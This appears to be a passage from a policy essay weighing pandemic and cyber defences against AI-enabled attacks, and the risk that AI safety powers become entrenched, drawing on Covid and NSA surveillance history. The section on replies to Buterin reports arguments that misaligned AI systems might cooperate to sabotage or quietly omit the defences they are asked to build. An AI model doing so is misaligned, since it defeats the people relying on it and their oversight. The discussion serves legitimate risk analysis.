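Ultraviolet-C light inactivates microbes in the air. The conventional kind can injure skin and eyes, so installers aim it across the upper part of a room, where air currents carry microbes into the beam. Far-ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, barely penetrates the skin and can shine on a whole room while people are in it.

In a randomised trial, conventional lamps in the common rooms of care homes reduced respiratory infections by only about 9 per cent. The far-ultraviolet result in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) looks far better at first. In that six-month trial, ten Danish care homes carried on as usual, one installed lamps in its common rooms and another installed them in its common rooms and bedrooms. After adjustment for age, the home with lamps only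 in common rooms had 88 per cent fewer infections that needed hospital treatment.

The rate was only 31 per cent lower in the home that also had lamps in its bedrooms, where the benefit should have been even larger, and the uncertainty ranged from a 77 per cent fall to a doubling. With one home in each group and no random assignment, other differences between the homes could easily explain the results. The home with the large improvement also cleaned its common rooms every day, which most of the others did not. The count included urinary infections, many of which come from a patient's own bacteria. One author works for the lamp manufacturer. Kristensen and colleagues call the findings preliminary and know of only one randomised trial of far-ultraviolet light in care homes, which is still under way.

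The light also starts chemical reactions that can produce ozone and fine particles. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, tested commercial lamps for this effect in a small conference room. These pollutants matter for liberty as well as health, because pupils and prisoners cannot simply leave a room if they object to the lamps.

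Lerner and colleagues consider far-ultraviolet light very promising but think its long-term safety and effectiveness need more study. For now they recommend upper-room lamps and portable air cleaners in places where people spend much of the day, though they wrote before the English trial was published. Even hospitals are still experimenting with upper-room lamps. CHAIR's *Canadian Hospitals Prepare to Test the Final Step in Engineered Infection Prevention* (2026) announced in October that hospitals in Winnipeg and British Columbia planned to pilot them throughout their facilities.

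If the technology is shown to work, governments could require clean indoor air through building codes, much as they require fire exits. Owners would have to pay for it and accept inspections of their equipment, but the inspectors would learn nothing about the people inside.

### Masks and vaccines

An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of particles, so someone whose mask fits perfectly inhales about a twentieth as much virus as they would without it. Leaks increase that amount in practice. Masks protect their wearers even if nobody else cooperates, which would help nurses and power station workers keep essential services going in a severe pandemic.

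Few people will wear a mask every day against an attack that has not happened. Lerner and colleagues expect that requiring it would lead to widespread refusal and harm education and mental health. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), AI policy researcher Helen Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment. A stockpile restricts nobody's freedom, though an order to wear the masks would, as many people felt during Covid. A government with enough good masks might be able to rely more on volunteers and less on closing schools and workplaces.

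Vaccines are slower. Scientists designed a Covid vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome, but testing and manufacturing took most of a year. An attacker might also design a virus to evade existing vaccines. Toner therefore suggests work on a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that act against many viruses, and factories that can expand production quickly. Buterin hopes for treatments that strengthen the immune system in general and that communities could make locally. People can choose whether to take such treatments, so they conflict with liberty only if a government or an employer makes them compulsory.

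### Early warning

Early detection makes the other measures more effective. If the number of infected people doubles every three days, detecting the outbreak a week sooner means detecting it when about a fifth as many people are infected.

Sewage is a convenient place to look for pathogens. A sample from a city's treatment plant mixes the waste of hundreds of thousands of people and reveals almost nothing about any one of them. The usual laboratory test, PCR, finds only the sequences it is designed to detect, while sequencing can read whatever genetic material is in the sample, including that of a virus nobody has seen before.

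The privacy problem grows as each sample covers fewer people. Sewage from a single hostel or aeroplane could point to a few people, and it contains human DNA and traces of drugs as well as viruses. A health agency could sample only large areas, delete human sequences before storing the data and bar the police from using it. Without such rules, an immigration service or a drug squad might ask for the same samples.

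Buterin imagines personal testing devices that detect an infection within hours and inform the infected person. If the device tells no one else, that person decides whether to stay at home. Reporting results to the authorities as well might catch more cases, but it would create a record of people's health and perhaps of where they had been. Tests reduce transmission only if people act on the results, so paying infected people to stay at home might reduce it more than a reporting duty that makes them afraid to test.

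Looking for a circulating virus is still far less intrusive than looking for the person making it. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes finding such people without a world government by using "active shields", networks of sensors that collect encrypted data and whose operators monitor one another. But it says that telling a dangerous small laboratory from a harmless one using molecular evidence may require "almost unimaginable surveillance levels". Sewage sampling doesn't need that surveillance because it detects a pathogen only after it has begun to spread, but for the same reason it cannot save the first victims.

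### Whether the measures would stop a pandemic

Buterin estimates that these measures could together reduce the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. He suggests a factor of 4 from better air, 3 from infected people learning immediately that they should quarantine, and 1.5 from a simple boost to the immune system in the airways, for a combined factor of 18.

Epidemiologists measure contagiousness by the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. For measles, the most contagious common disease, this is around 15. An outbreak dies out when the number stays below one. An 18-fold reduction would bring measles down to about 0.8, but a tenfold reduction, the lower end of Buterin's range, would only bring it down to 1.5, and the disease would keep spreading.

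His three figures are guesses, and the trials in care homes suggest that the one for air could be much too high. The result also depends on nearly everyone having the protection. If a measure cuts transmission by a factor of *k* where people use it, and it covers a share *a* of all transmission, the share that remains is 1 − *a* + *a*/*k*. A fourfold reduction that covers half of transmission therefore leaves 62.5 per cent of it, an overall reduction by a factor of 1.6.

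The table compares a disease as contagious as measles with one that starts at 2.5, close to many early estimates for Covid.

| Assumption | Air | Tests | Immunity | Combined reduction | New cases per case, from 15 | New cases per case, from 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buterin's figures | 4 | 3 | 1.5 | 18 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weaker effects | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Buterin's figures, half of transmission covered | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.9 |

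Modest measures could stop a disease like early Covid but not one like measles. On Buterin's figures, each measure would have to cover about 97 per cent of transmission to stop measles.

Multiplying the figures also assumes that each measure prevents the same share of infections whether or not the others are in use. In practice, the measures may all miss the same infections. Suppose a fifth of transmission happens within households, where neither cleaner air nor quarantine makes any difference. Each person with the measles-like disease would then infect about 2.7 others on average, even if everything else worked as Buterin hopes.

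Another difficulty is timing, because most testing can be used in advance only against known pathogens, as Lerner and colleagues point out. Until scientists identify the new virus and develop a test, quarantine can't provide its threefold reduction, and each person with the same disease would infect 2.5 others on average. The disease would still spread far more slowly than without any defences, giving scientists more time to develop the test.

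### Safer software

Buterin expects software's defenders to win in the long run, although attackers who use AI to find flaws seem to have the advantage because they need only one. If everyone has the same tools, developers can use them to find and fix flaws before releasing a program. For the most critical systems, they can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires. Buterin accepts that the specification may itself be wrong, and that companies will probably use much of the gain to produce more software instead of safer software.

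His optimism has some precedent. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan note in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that automated tools have found flaws at a superhuman scale for years. Anyone could download the tools, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. Still, the earlier transition to a connected world was painful, and at one point 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

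A fix also does nothing until somebody installs it. Kapoor and Narayanan worry most about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, which often lack the staff to defend themselves. They want public money for AI-assisted testing of these systems and for rewards to people who report flaws. Better software security also increases privacy, because fixing a flaw keeps out spies as well as criminals.

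### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm, as one of their main defences against the misuse of AI. They contrast it with "extraordinary" government intervention. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it targets undemonstrated harms, restricts people not responsible for them, and bypasses normal lawmaking.

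Their practical argument is that restriction depends on a single point of control, which weakens as open-weight models catch up. To stop a dangerous ability from spreading, a government would have to restrict more and more models, papers and researchers. It would face the same choice again with the next powerful technology.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) give an example of how fast that point of control weakens. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for about a tenth of the price. They warn that overseeing developers could eventually mean overseeing individual citizens.

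Toner accepts that a delay can still be useful. She calls the time between a capability's first appearance at a leading company and its general availability an "adaptation buffer", which society should use to build defences. If open models trail the leading ones by six to twelve months, as Alexander expects, there is enough time to repair a great deal of software but far too little to refit most buildings or develop a new kind of vaccine. Work on biological defences therefore has to begin well before a dangerous model exists.

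In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to transform society and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They want a broad set of defences, of which aligning AI systems with human intentions is only one, and they call resilience the most neglected part.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that resilience has been neglected, despite its usefulness, because ordinary government is difficult. A president can restrict a few companies by decree, while resilience requires legislation, funding and cooperation among thousands of hospitals, utilities and local authorities. This explanation is fair, but it also weakens their case, because a government that cannot manage the less intrusive option may turn to the more intrusive one after an attack.

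### The replies to Buterin

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with much of Buterin's essay. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), he wrote that armour is preferable when it is an option, but that sometimes it isn't. His example was murder, which societies deal with by hunting down murderers because it would not be feasible to give everyone body armour all the time. He would decide case by case, and he thinks the priority for superintelligence is to make sure the most powerful systems are trustworthy.

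The comparison with murder supports having police, but it does not support watching everyone. Detectives usually start with a crime or a suspect and need a warrant to search a home. However, the comparison fits a pandemic badly, because catching the culprit afterwards does not stop the virus from spreading. If protective measures fail against a virus used as a weapon, the pressure to find attackers in advance will be much greater than it is for murder.

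Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated halting AI development, objected in the comments under Kokotajlo's post that societies do not build defences in time. He asked why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. He added that even Covid had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences.

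The record since then mostly supports Yudkowsky. Nearly seven years after Covid appeared, researchers are still running basic trials of clean air. Money may be less of an obstacle than it was. Woollaston (2026) reports in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". This is a commitment rather than a working defence, but Yudkowsky's objection is about what societies choose to do, which can change.

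Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, raised a problem that money would not solve. In Buterin's scenario, AI systems invent and build most of the new defences. If the best systems are misaligned and cooperate, they can neglect the defences that would stop them, or build poor versions. Demski also thinks a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any that people had prepared for.

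Tom Davidson, another commenter, was more hopeful. He suggested that a company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts make their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea, its developers would have some evidence of sabotage and could train against it. Kokotajlo answered that an untrustworthy AI could run many impressive projects and leave out only the few that mattered, without enough people agreeing that this was suspicious. Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought determined pressure from the whole company would make a difference. Kokotajlo accepted that, but expected the company's leaders to trust their AI.

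Demski's objection is weaker for defences that people finish before such systems exist. An air filter that an ordinary contractor installs this year will keep filtering air whatever goals a later AI has. Buterin also says his defences will work only if local authorities control physical security and the hostile AI can neither hack every defence at once nor control the information people receive. He acknowledges that these conditions may not hold, and favours slowing down superintelligence to allow more time to prepare.

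### Pandemics and loss of control

The case for these defences is therefore much stronger against pandemics than against loss of control. A human attacker has to release a physical pathogen, and each layer of protection reduces the harm whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. If better air-cleaning systems succeed where portable filters failed, they would also reduce colds and flu, so much of the spending could be worthwhile even without an attack. But nobody has shown that today's measures would contain a disease as contagious as measles, and air filters would do nothing against a disease that spread by touch or through food.

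Better software security helps with both dangers, since July's intrusion into Hugging Face depended on flaws in ordinary computer systems. It would do little against an AI that people had willingly put in charge. Toner says that adaptation buffers address misuse, not AI takeover, and doubts they would be enough if several new dangers arrived within a few years. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* forecasts such a period, in which AI begins to improve itself within two to ten years and soon overcomes the limits that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. If that forecast is right, governments will still need rules for the companies that train the most powerful systems, however well buildings are protected.

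## How safety powers can be kept and misused

Rules on the most powerful AI systems have to be enforced, and an agency that can stop a training run, withhold chips or switch off a data centre has power over everyone who depends on AI, which may eventually mean most of the economy. Where courts and legislatures are weak, the people who run the agency could use this power against rivals and critics, and they might never have to give it up. The safety controls would then have led to authoritarian lock-in, which is itself a catastrophe.

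### Why totalitarian regimes have ended so far

The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes edited by Bostrom and Ćirković. His post *What the Future Holds* gives the highlights. The worst regimes of the twentieth century did not last very long. Hitler's ended in military defeat after less than thirteen years. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death China let people return to fairly normal lives.

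Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky, and thinks the answer depends on succession. A dictator's successors have to know enough about other countries to compete with them, but what they learn about life in freer ones weakens their belief in the system. A totalitarian world government would not have this problem, because there would be no freer country to compare it with and no foreign army to fear. Its subjects also could not emigrate, as an essay from the Cato Institute points out.

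Technology could also make such a regime last longer. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* lists better surveillance, longer lives for leaders, and lie detectors that would keep anyone with doubts out of office. A regime that used AI systems as police and soldiers would need fewer people to stay loyal. But mobile phones and encrypted messages help people organise against a government.

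Caplan warns, in a chapter quoted by Econlib (2008), that "overblown doomsday worries" could be used to justify a world government that turns totalitarian. He estimates a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower, because most long-lasting regimes would still end eventually. Neither estimate is based on data. If Caplan's 5 per cent were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 0.25 percentage points would fall in the next fifty. Anyone who expects AI to make lock-in much easier would put more of the risk in this century.

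Critics of severe chip controls apply the same reasoning to AI. The enforcers would need strong powers and would control an important resource, so whoever directed them would be unusually powerful. They think this is especially dangerous while many democracies are weakening, because a leader who already ignores courts and legislatures could take over the system. Some of these critics still accept export controls and know-your-customer rules. They object to treating delay as the only downside of a slowdown.

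Governments can end up keeping safety powers without having planned to. Leicht expects American restrictions on AI to accumulate one incident at a time, as officials overreach, retreat partway after protests and keep some of the new restrictions. A government with the most advanced AI could also reinforce its control by using that AI to watch for anyone else developing a rival system.

### Plans that lose their protections

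Even a careful plan such as Plan A, which combines monitored data centres with promises of privacy, could turn into a worse one. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* expected governments to replace any plan that spreads power with a similar one that concentrates it. The commenter thought only a very alert public could prevent this, and did not expect the public to be that alert. A defender of the plan replied that concentration of power is a matter of degree, and that several governments sharing power, some of them real democracies, would be far less dangerous than a single dictator.

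The commenter is right about motives but overgeneralizes about results. A protection can survive if someone who could wreck the deal needs it. The United States and China would each rely on research transparency to see what the other's companies were doing, so neither could drop it without alarming the other. Zero data retention is a much weaker protection because it protects only users, who have no seat at the negotiations.

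Another commenter suggested that privacy might have powerful supporters after all. European governments would want to use AI for state secrets without spying on one another, so they might build an auditing system that ordinary customers could also rely on. The critic who wrote the essay doubted that Europe would open such a system to foreigners and had more faith in small companies that sell privacy.

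The same critic notes that Plan A says little about how governments would settle disputes. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want a ban and Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents bargain and threaten until one gives way. Most agreements set rules for disputes so that the outcome does not depend entirely on who is stronger. Without such rules, a country might also use the shutdown switch for reasons unrelated to safety. A country whose economy depended less on AI, for example, could gain an advantage by stopping everyone's chips.

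Kokotajlo and his co-authors had considered adding more structure but decided against it. They replied to the critic that even a loose deal would improve on the present, and that they would welcome a better design. The lack of structure is a serious problem for due process, because a company or citizen harmed by a decision would have no rule to cite in an appeal.

### American telephone records after 2001

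The surveillance that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 is a useful test of these fears because an official watchdog later saw the classified evidence. That watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (2014), investigated the National Security Agency's collection of telephone records, which began within months of the attacks. The agency gathered nearly all the records of certain American phone companies, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what anyone said.

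At first the programme relied on presidential orders, renewed every 30 to 45 days. In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret, approved it under Section 215 of the Patriot Act and then renewed its approval about every 90 days. The public found out only in June 2013, through Edward Snowden's leaks. That August a judge of the court wrote its first opinion explaining why the programme was legal.

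The safeguards were strict on paper. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 officials had to find reasonable suspicion that it was linked to terrorism. But the analyst could then look up the number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If every number had 100 contacts and none overlapped, one search would reach about a million numbers.

The board concluded that the programme had "minimal value" against terrorism. It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to an investigation. In seven years, they had arguably helped to identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board also concluded that the programme was illegal, because Section 215 let the FBI obtain records relevant to an investigation, but the NSA was collecting everybody's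 records every day. ABA Journal's *NSA phone records collection program is illegal and ineffective* reports that two of the five members did not agree with the report's conclusions.

Yet the board found no bad faith or significant deliberate misuse. The breaches it examined came from the programme's size and complexity. The case is weak evidence that surveillance leads to tyranny, but much stronger evidence that a government can keep an intrusive power for over a decade without showing that it works, even with a court renewing it every three months.

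Congress replaced bulk collection in 2015 with a narrower system, in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA requested those connected to a suspect. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) describes the board's finding that the new system contributed to 15 intelligence reports between 2015 and 2019, only two of which gave the FBI information it did not already have. One led the FBI to vet a person and take no further action, and the other led to an investigation. The NSA suspended the system in early 2019 because it had trouble complying with the rules, and the system's legal authority expired the following year.

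Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, a different power that Congress passed in 2008, survived. It lets agencies obtain the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies. The agencies also pick up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI has been able to search for these without a warrant. The oversight board judged the programme valuable in a separate report in 2014, and the government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it (McDaniel, 2026, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*). But a court opinion released in 2023 revealed improper FBI searches on a large scale, including for protesters and donors to a political campaign.

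Section 702 has an expiry date, and in April 2026 lawmakers from both parties used the deadline to demand a warrant requirement. *Keep Pushing* (Guariglia, 2026) reports that they won a ten-day extension to keep arguing. In June another attempt at a temporary extension failed, with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). McDaniel explains that the collection could continue even if the law lapsed, because a court authorises it for a year at a time and the companies must cooperate until that year ends.

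The United States ended the phone records programme, which had little value, and continues to debate Section 702, which has more. But the first repeal came only after a leak. The court and the members of Congress who knew about the programme had let it continue for years.

### Covid emergency powers

Covid provides a broader test, because nearly every government took emergency measures within a few weeks. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, found that by the end of November 2020, 61 per cent of countries had taken at least one measure that was illegal, disproportionate, without a time limit or unrelated to the emergency. The share was 43 per cent among democracies and 90 per cent among other countries. Researchers at V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy, followed 144 countries in 2020 and found no sign that those that broke democratic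 standards had fewer Covid deaths.

Most of the harshest Covid restrictions ended, and by 2023 governments almost everywhere had stopped ordering healthy people to stay at home. Britain's Coronavirus Act had a two-year limit, and most of its temporary powers expired in March 2022. But ministers had imposed most of England's lockdown rules under a 1984 public health law, which has no expiry date and is still in force.

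In some American states, health officials ended up with less power than they had before the pandemic. Kaiser Health News found that by September 2021, at least 26 states had passed laws limiting public health powers. A government facing a worse pandemic might badly need some of those powers, so overusing a safety power can reduce safety as well as liberty.

In March 2020 Hungary's parliament let the government rule by decree with no end date. That emergency ended in June, but the government declared another in the autumn. In May 2022, days before the last Covid emergency expired, the governing majority amended the constitution to allow a state of emergency over a war in a neighbouring country, and the government immediately declared one because of the war in Ukraine. It was still extending that emergency in 2025.

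Governments can also find new uses for data they collect for safety. Singapore promised to use information from its TraceTogether app only for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government admitted that the police could demand the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police access to seven kinds of serious crime. Apple and Google's contact-tracing system kept the record of encounters on people's own phones, so the police had no central list of contacts to demand.

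These cases suggest that strong institutions matter more than the wording of an emergency law, but they don't show how often a power over AI would outlast its purpose. Lockdowns were visible, expensive and unpopular, so people had strong reasons to demand that they end. Monitoring inside a data centre would inconvenience almost nobody day to day, and in that respect it is more like the collection of phone records.

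### What disasters do to liberty

In both histories, the new powers came after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act 45 days after the September 11 attacks. Leicht cites it as an example of how a legislature that acts late and in a hurry tends to hand power to the executive. If better airport security had stopped the hijackers, Americans would probably have kept more of their privacy.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Caplan says that people normally respond to any disaster by demanding that it never happen again. He would prefer them to ask how many disasters are worth accepting, as they implicitly do with earthquake codes. A code strict enough to save every building would make housing hugely expensive. The advice is sensible, but governments cannot rely on voters to follow it after an engineered pandemic. A frightened public might accept searches of homes and private messages that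 it would reject today.

Screening DNA orders or cleaning indoor air may therefore protect liberty as well as lives. Suppose that an attack has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year and would lead to emergency powers as costly to liberty as 100 years of DNA screening. If screening halved the chance of the attack, the liberty it saved would on average exactly equal the liberty it cost, before anyone counted the lives. (All three numbers are invented.)

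This argument works only for measures that prevent disasters. The phone records programme took away Americans' privacy, and the oversight board could find no attack that it had prevented, so the programme also gave them no protection against the next round of emergency powers.

### Liberty without controls

Leaving AI alone could end liberty too. Democracies survive partly because even the most powerful people need the cooperation of many others, who can refuse. A superintelligence that obeyed one person could remove that need. Suppose the head of a government AI project decided to seize power. Congress could order the project to hand over its system, and the president could send soldiers to enforce the order, but a sufficiently capable system could help the project's head defeat them. The head of a company could do the same, and it would not matter much whether the country had been a democracy.

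This outcome depends on one group gaining a decisive lead before anyone else can react. If several companies and countries kept pace, they might end up in a messy struggle that left much of democracy intact. Nobody knows which is more likely, but a government that does nothing also risks its citizens' freedom.

Spreading AI widely might preserve the balance of power. Developers could give everyone a capable assistant, make the next generation only slightly better, release that to everyone, and repeat. A developer that kept the newest version for itself would then be too weak to defeat everyone who had the previous one. But progress would have to stay slow, and no company would slow down unless its rivals did. Even this plan would therefore need an international agreement, some monitoring of chips, and a way to stop anyone who cheated. The plan would also give more people the ability to cause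 a catastrophe.

Developers could instead train a superintelligence to refuse orders that violate people's rights. But the people who controlled the training could secretly leave out this safeguard, so outsiders would need a legal right to inspect the training. That law would have to pass before the developers became powerful enough to ignore it.

In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) describe both dangers using the "narrow corridor", an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. The idea is that a free society needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a public strong enough to restrain the state. Artificial general intelligence, AI that performs as well as skilled people across a wide range of mental tasks, could push a country out of the corridor on either side, toward a "despotic Leviathan", a state that sees and controls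 too much, or an "absent Leviathan", a state that private groups with powerful AI can ignore.

One way safety powers could be misused is by automating decisions that officials now make. A tax inspector or police officer uses judgement and can refuse a plainly unlawful order. An AI system might apply the rules more evenly, but if it obeys every order, replacing officials with it removes this check. Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, meaningful human oversight and rules that can adapt. These recommendations are reasonable but general, and they don't specify how much power a safety agency should have.

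### Comparing the two risks

The disagreement depends on how much controls on AI would change each risk and on how bad lock-in would be compared with a catastrophe. Suppose that controls would cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 6 per cent but raise the risk of lock-in from 2 to 5 per cent. If the badness of a catastrophe is 1 and the badness of lock-in is *b*, the expected loss is 0.10 + 0.02*b* without controls and 0.06 + 0.05*b* with them. Controls are worth having if 0.03*b* is less than 0.04, or *b* is less than 4/3. Two people who accept these probabilities should therefore disagree about controls if one thinks lock-in is as bad as a catastrophe and the other thinks it is one and a half times as bad.

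These numbers are invented, and small changes to them reverse the answer.

| Catastrophe risk, without and with controls | Lock-in risk, without and with controls | Controls are worth it if lock-in is |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 6% | 2% and 5% | less than 1.33 times as bad |
| 10% and 6% | 2% and 3% | less than 4 times as bad |
| 10% and 6% | 2% and 8% | less than 0.67 times as bad |
| 10% and 8% | 2% and 5% | less than 0.67 times as bad |
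| 10% and 4% | 2% and 5% | less than 2 times as bad |
| 10% and 6% | 6% and 5% | any amount as bad |

The last row represents the view that a race to build superintelligence is the most likely route to tyranny, so controls reduce both risks. Much of the argument between supporters and opponents of controls is about whether the starting figure for lock-in should be 2 per cent or 6 per cent.

The calculation also leaves out ordinary harms, such as delayed medical research and smaller losses of liberty. If these were as bad as a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the limit in the first row would fall from 1.33 to 1.

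The value of *b* is just as uncertain. Toby Ord, a philosopher quoted by 80,000 Hours, distinguishes a dark age, which leaves humanity's long-term prospects intact, from a dystopia that permanently destroys them. Suppose a fifth of lock-ins were permanent and twice as bad as a catastrophe, while the rest eventually ended and were a tenth as bad as one. Then *b* would average 0.48, and controls would pass in every row of the table. If half were permanent, *b* would average 1.05, and controls would fail in two rows. The kind of catastrophe matters too, since a pandemic that killed 15 per cent of humanity would be much less bad than extinction.

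No one can measure these inputs well enough to settle anything with this calculation, but it does show that a safeguard can be worth as much as a better control. Cutting the increase in lock-in risk from three percentage points to one raises the limit from 1.33 to 4, which would satisfy many people who now oppose controls.

### Expiry dates and courts

An expiry date is the usual remedy for a power that might last too long. The court renewed the phone records programme roughly thirty times in secret, which shows how easily renewal becomes routine. Section 702 shows that expiry gives reformers more leverage when the legislature has to vote in public. Renewing an AI control should therefore require a public vote in the legislature, preceded by published evidence that the control has worked. The law should also specify what happens to the data after expiry, and it should not let an old authorisation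 extend the power past that date.

If a government builds a shutdown switch into millions of chips, the switch will still be there after the law authorizing it expires. Engineers could make the switch depend on secret keys that the authorities must destroy at that point, but outsiders would need a way to confirm that no copies remained.

Court approval is useful if the judges hear both sides. The surveillance court normally heard only from the government, and the oversight board proposed a special advocate to argue against it in suitable cases. In 2015 Congress let the court appoint outside experts for important new questions. A court ruling on AI would need similar help, because a judge who cannot assess a claim that a model is dangerous will probably defer to whoever makes it. Companies and users should also be able to appeal an order after it takes effect, and at least an advocate with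 security clearance should be able to see the secret evidence.

### Divided control

Requiring several bodies to agree makes a power harder to misuse, but also harder to use in a real emergency. Suppose three independent bodies each have a 10 per cent chance of supporting an abuse and a 10 per cent chance of wrongly refusing to act in an emergency. If all three have to agree, an abuse succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, but the power fails in about 27 per cent of emergencies. If any one can act alone, an abuse succeeds about 27 per cent of the time and the power fails in 0.1 per cent of emergencies. If two of the three have to agree, both rates are about 2.8 per cent.

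A majority rule therefore looks like a good compromise, provided the bodies are independent. If one president appoints the members of all three, they may all support the same abuse, and the true risk could be close to 10 per cent.

Buterin described a version for AI chips in a January 2025 essay. The largest AI computers would need weekly signatures from three international bodies to keep running, so any one body could stop them by refusing to sign. That makes an unjustified shutdown fairly likely. But a signature would have to authorise every computer or none, which limits what an abuser could gain, as with Plan A's shutdown switch. This limit may be a better safeguard than trying to pick trustworthy people.

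The all-or-nothing design suits a shutdown switch much better than a surveillance system. A government that searches private messages can target individuals, and there is no obvious way to make it search everyone or no one without making the intrusion worse.

### Public records and outside inspectors

Secrecy protected the phone records programme for longer than any law did. An AI safety agency could publish how many training runs it had blocked, how many conversations its staff had read and how often a court had refused its requests, without revealing how to make a weapon. Leicht warns that once officials classify information about frontier models, nobody outside the intelligence agencies can check their claims. Leicht therefore wants civilian agencies to stay involved and whistleblowers to have better protection.

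Outside inspectors can supply some of the missing knowledge. After the Hugging Face incident, the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research examined what had gone wrong at OpenAI, and Leicht thinks many people would have trusted an intelligence agency much less to do this. Leicht also suggests an investigator modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence about air crashes but cannot regulate airlines. Such an investigator would have less to gain from exaggerating a danger because it could not ban anything.

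Inspectors' independence depends on the people who appoint and pay them. In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the oversight board that had judged the phone records programme, which left the board without a quorum. A plan for controlling AI should therefore include inspectors from several countries or institutions, so that no one leader can dismiss them all.

### Agreeing on triggers in advance

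Buterin suggests that supporters and opponents of a slowdown agree in advance on what would justify one, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. This could make governments less likely to write bad laws in a panic. People could debate the new powers calmly, before they knew who would be in office. A government that wanted more than the agreed powers after a disaster would have to explain why.

Unemployment would be a poor trigger for safety powers against most of these dangers. The American rate reached about 25 per cent in the Great Depression but stayed below 15 per cent even in April 2020. An AI system could escape human control, or help someone make a virus, while unemployment was low. A better trigger, more directly tied to the danger, might be a finding by several independent evaluators that a model could copy itself out of its developer's systems and keep running. Another might be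 a confirmed attack in which AI had supplied a step the attackers could not have managed alone.

The agreement would also have to specify who decides that the event has happened, which power it allows and when that power ends. Otherwise a president could declare that almost any incident was such an event. Each event should allow only a power that would help with that danger. For example, an AI's escape from a company's servers might justify halting training at large data centres, but it would not justify reading customers' messages.

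A trigger for safety powers cannot help if the first clear sign of danger is the catastrophe itself, so some modest controls have to be in place beforehand. It also cannot bind a government with enough votes to rewrite it, as Hungary's government did when it added war in a neighbouring country to the list of emergencies.

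## Whether near-term forecasts leave the problem out

Agreeing on triggers in advance requires guessing which dangers will appear first and how governments will react. AI forecasts are an obvious source of such guesses. Critics complain that forecasters describe terrorists or machines gaining the means to kill millions but write little about what frightened governments would then do to everyone else.

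### A test of completeness

A forecast in which many people or AI systems gain the power to cause a catastrophe cannot ignore civil liberties the way a forecast of chip sales can, because governments would notice. To be complete, it should include how governments respond, how much the response restricts people's rights, and how it changes later events. The forecaster may conclude that governments would do nothing, but that is also a prediction and needs a reason. Since a forecast written as a story can follow only one path, describing the most likely response is enough.

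Suppose an outcome such as an AI takeover has probability *q* if governments do not respond and *q′* if they do. If *r* is the chance that they respond, the true probability is (1 − *r*)*q* + *rq′*. A forecaster who forgets the response reports *q*, which is too high by *r*(*q* − *q′*). The omission therefore matters more when governments are more likely to respond and when their response would lower the probability more. With invented values of 60 per cent for *q*, 40 per cent for *q′* and one half for *r*, the forecaster reports 60 per cent when the true probability is 50 per cent.

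A forecast is merely narrow if it leaves out a government response that would hardly change the outcome, since the omission then causes almost no error. It is incomplete if the forecaster has not considered a response that could change the outcome a good deal, and wrong if it predicts one response and governments choose another.

### *AI 2027*

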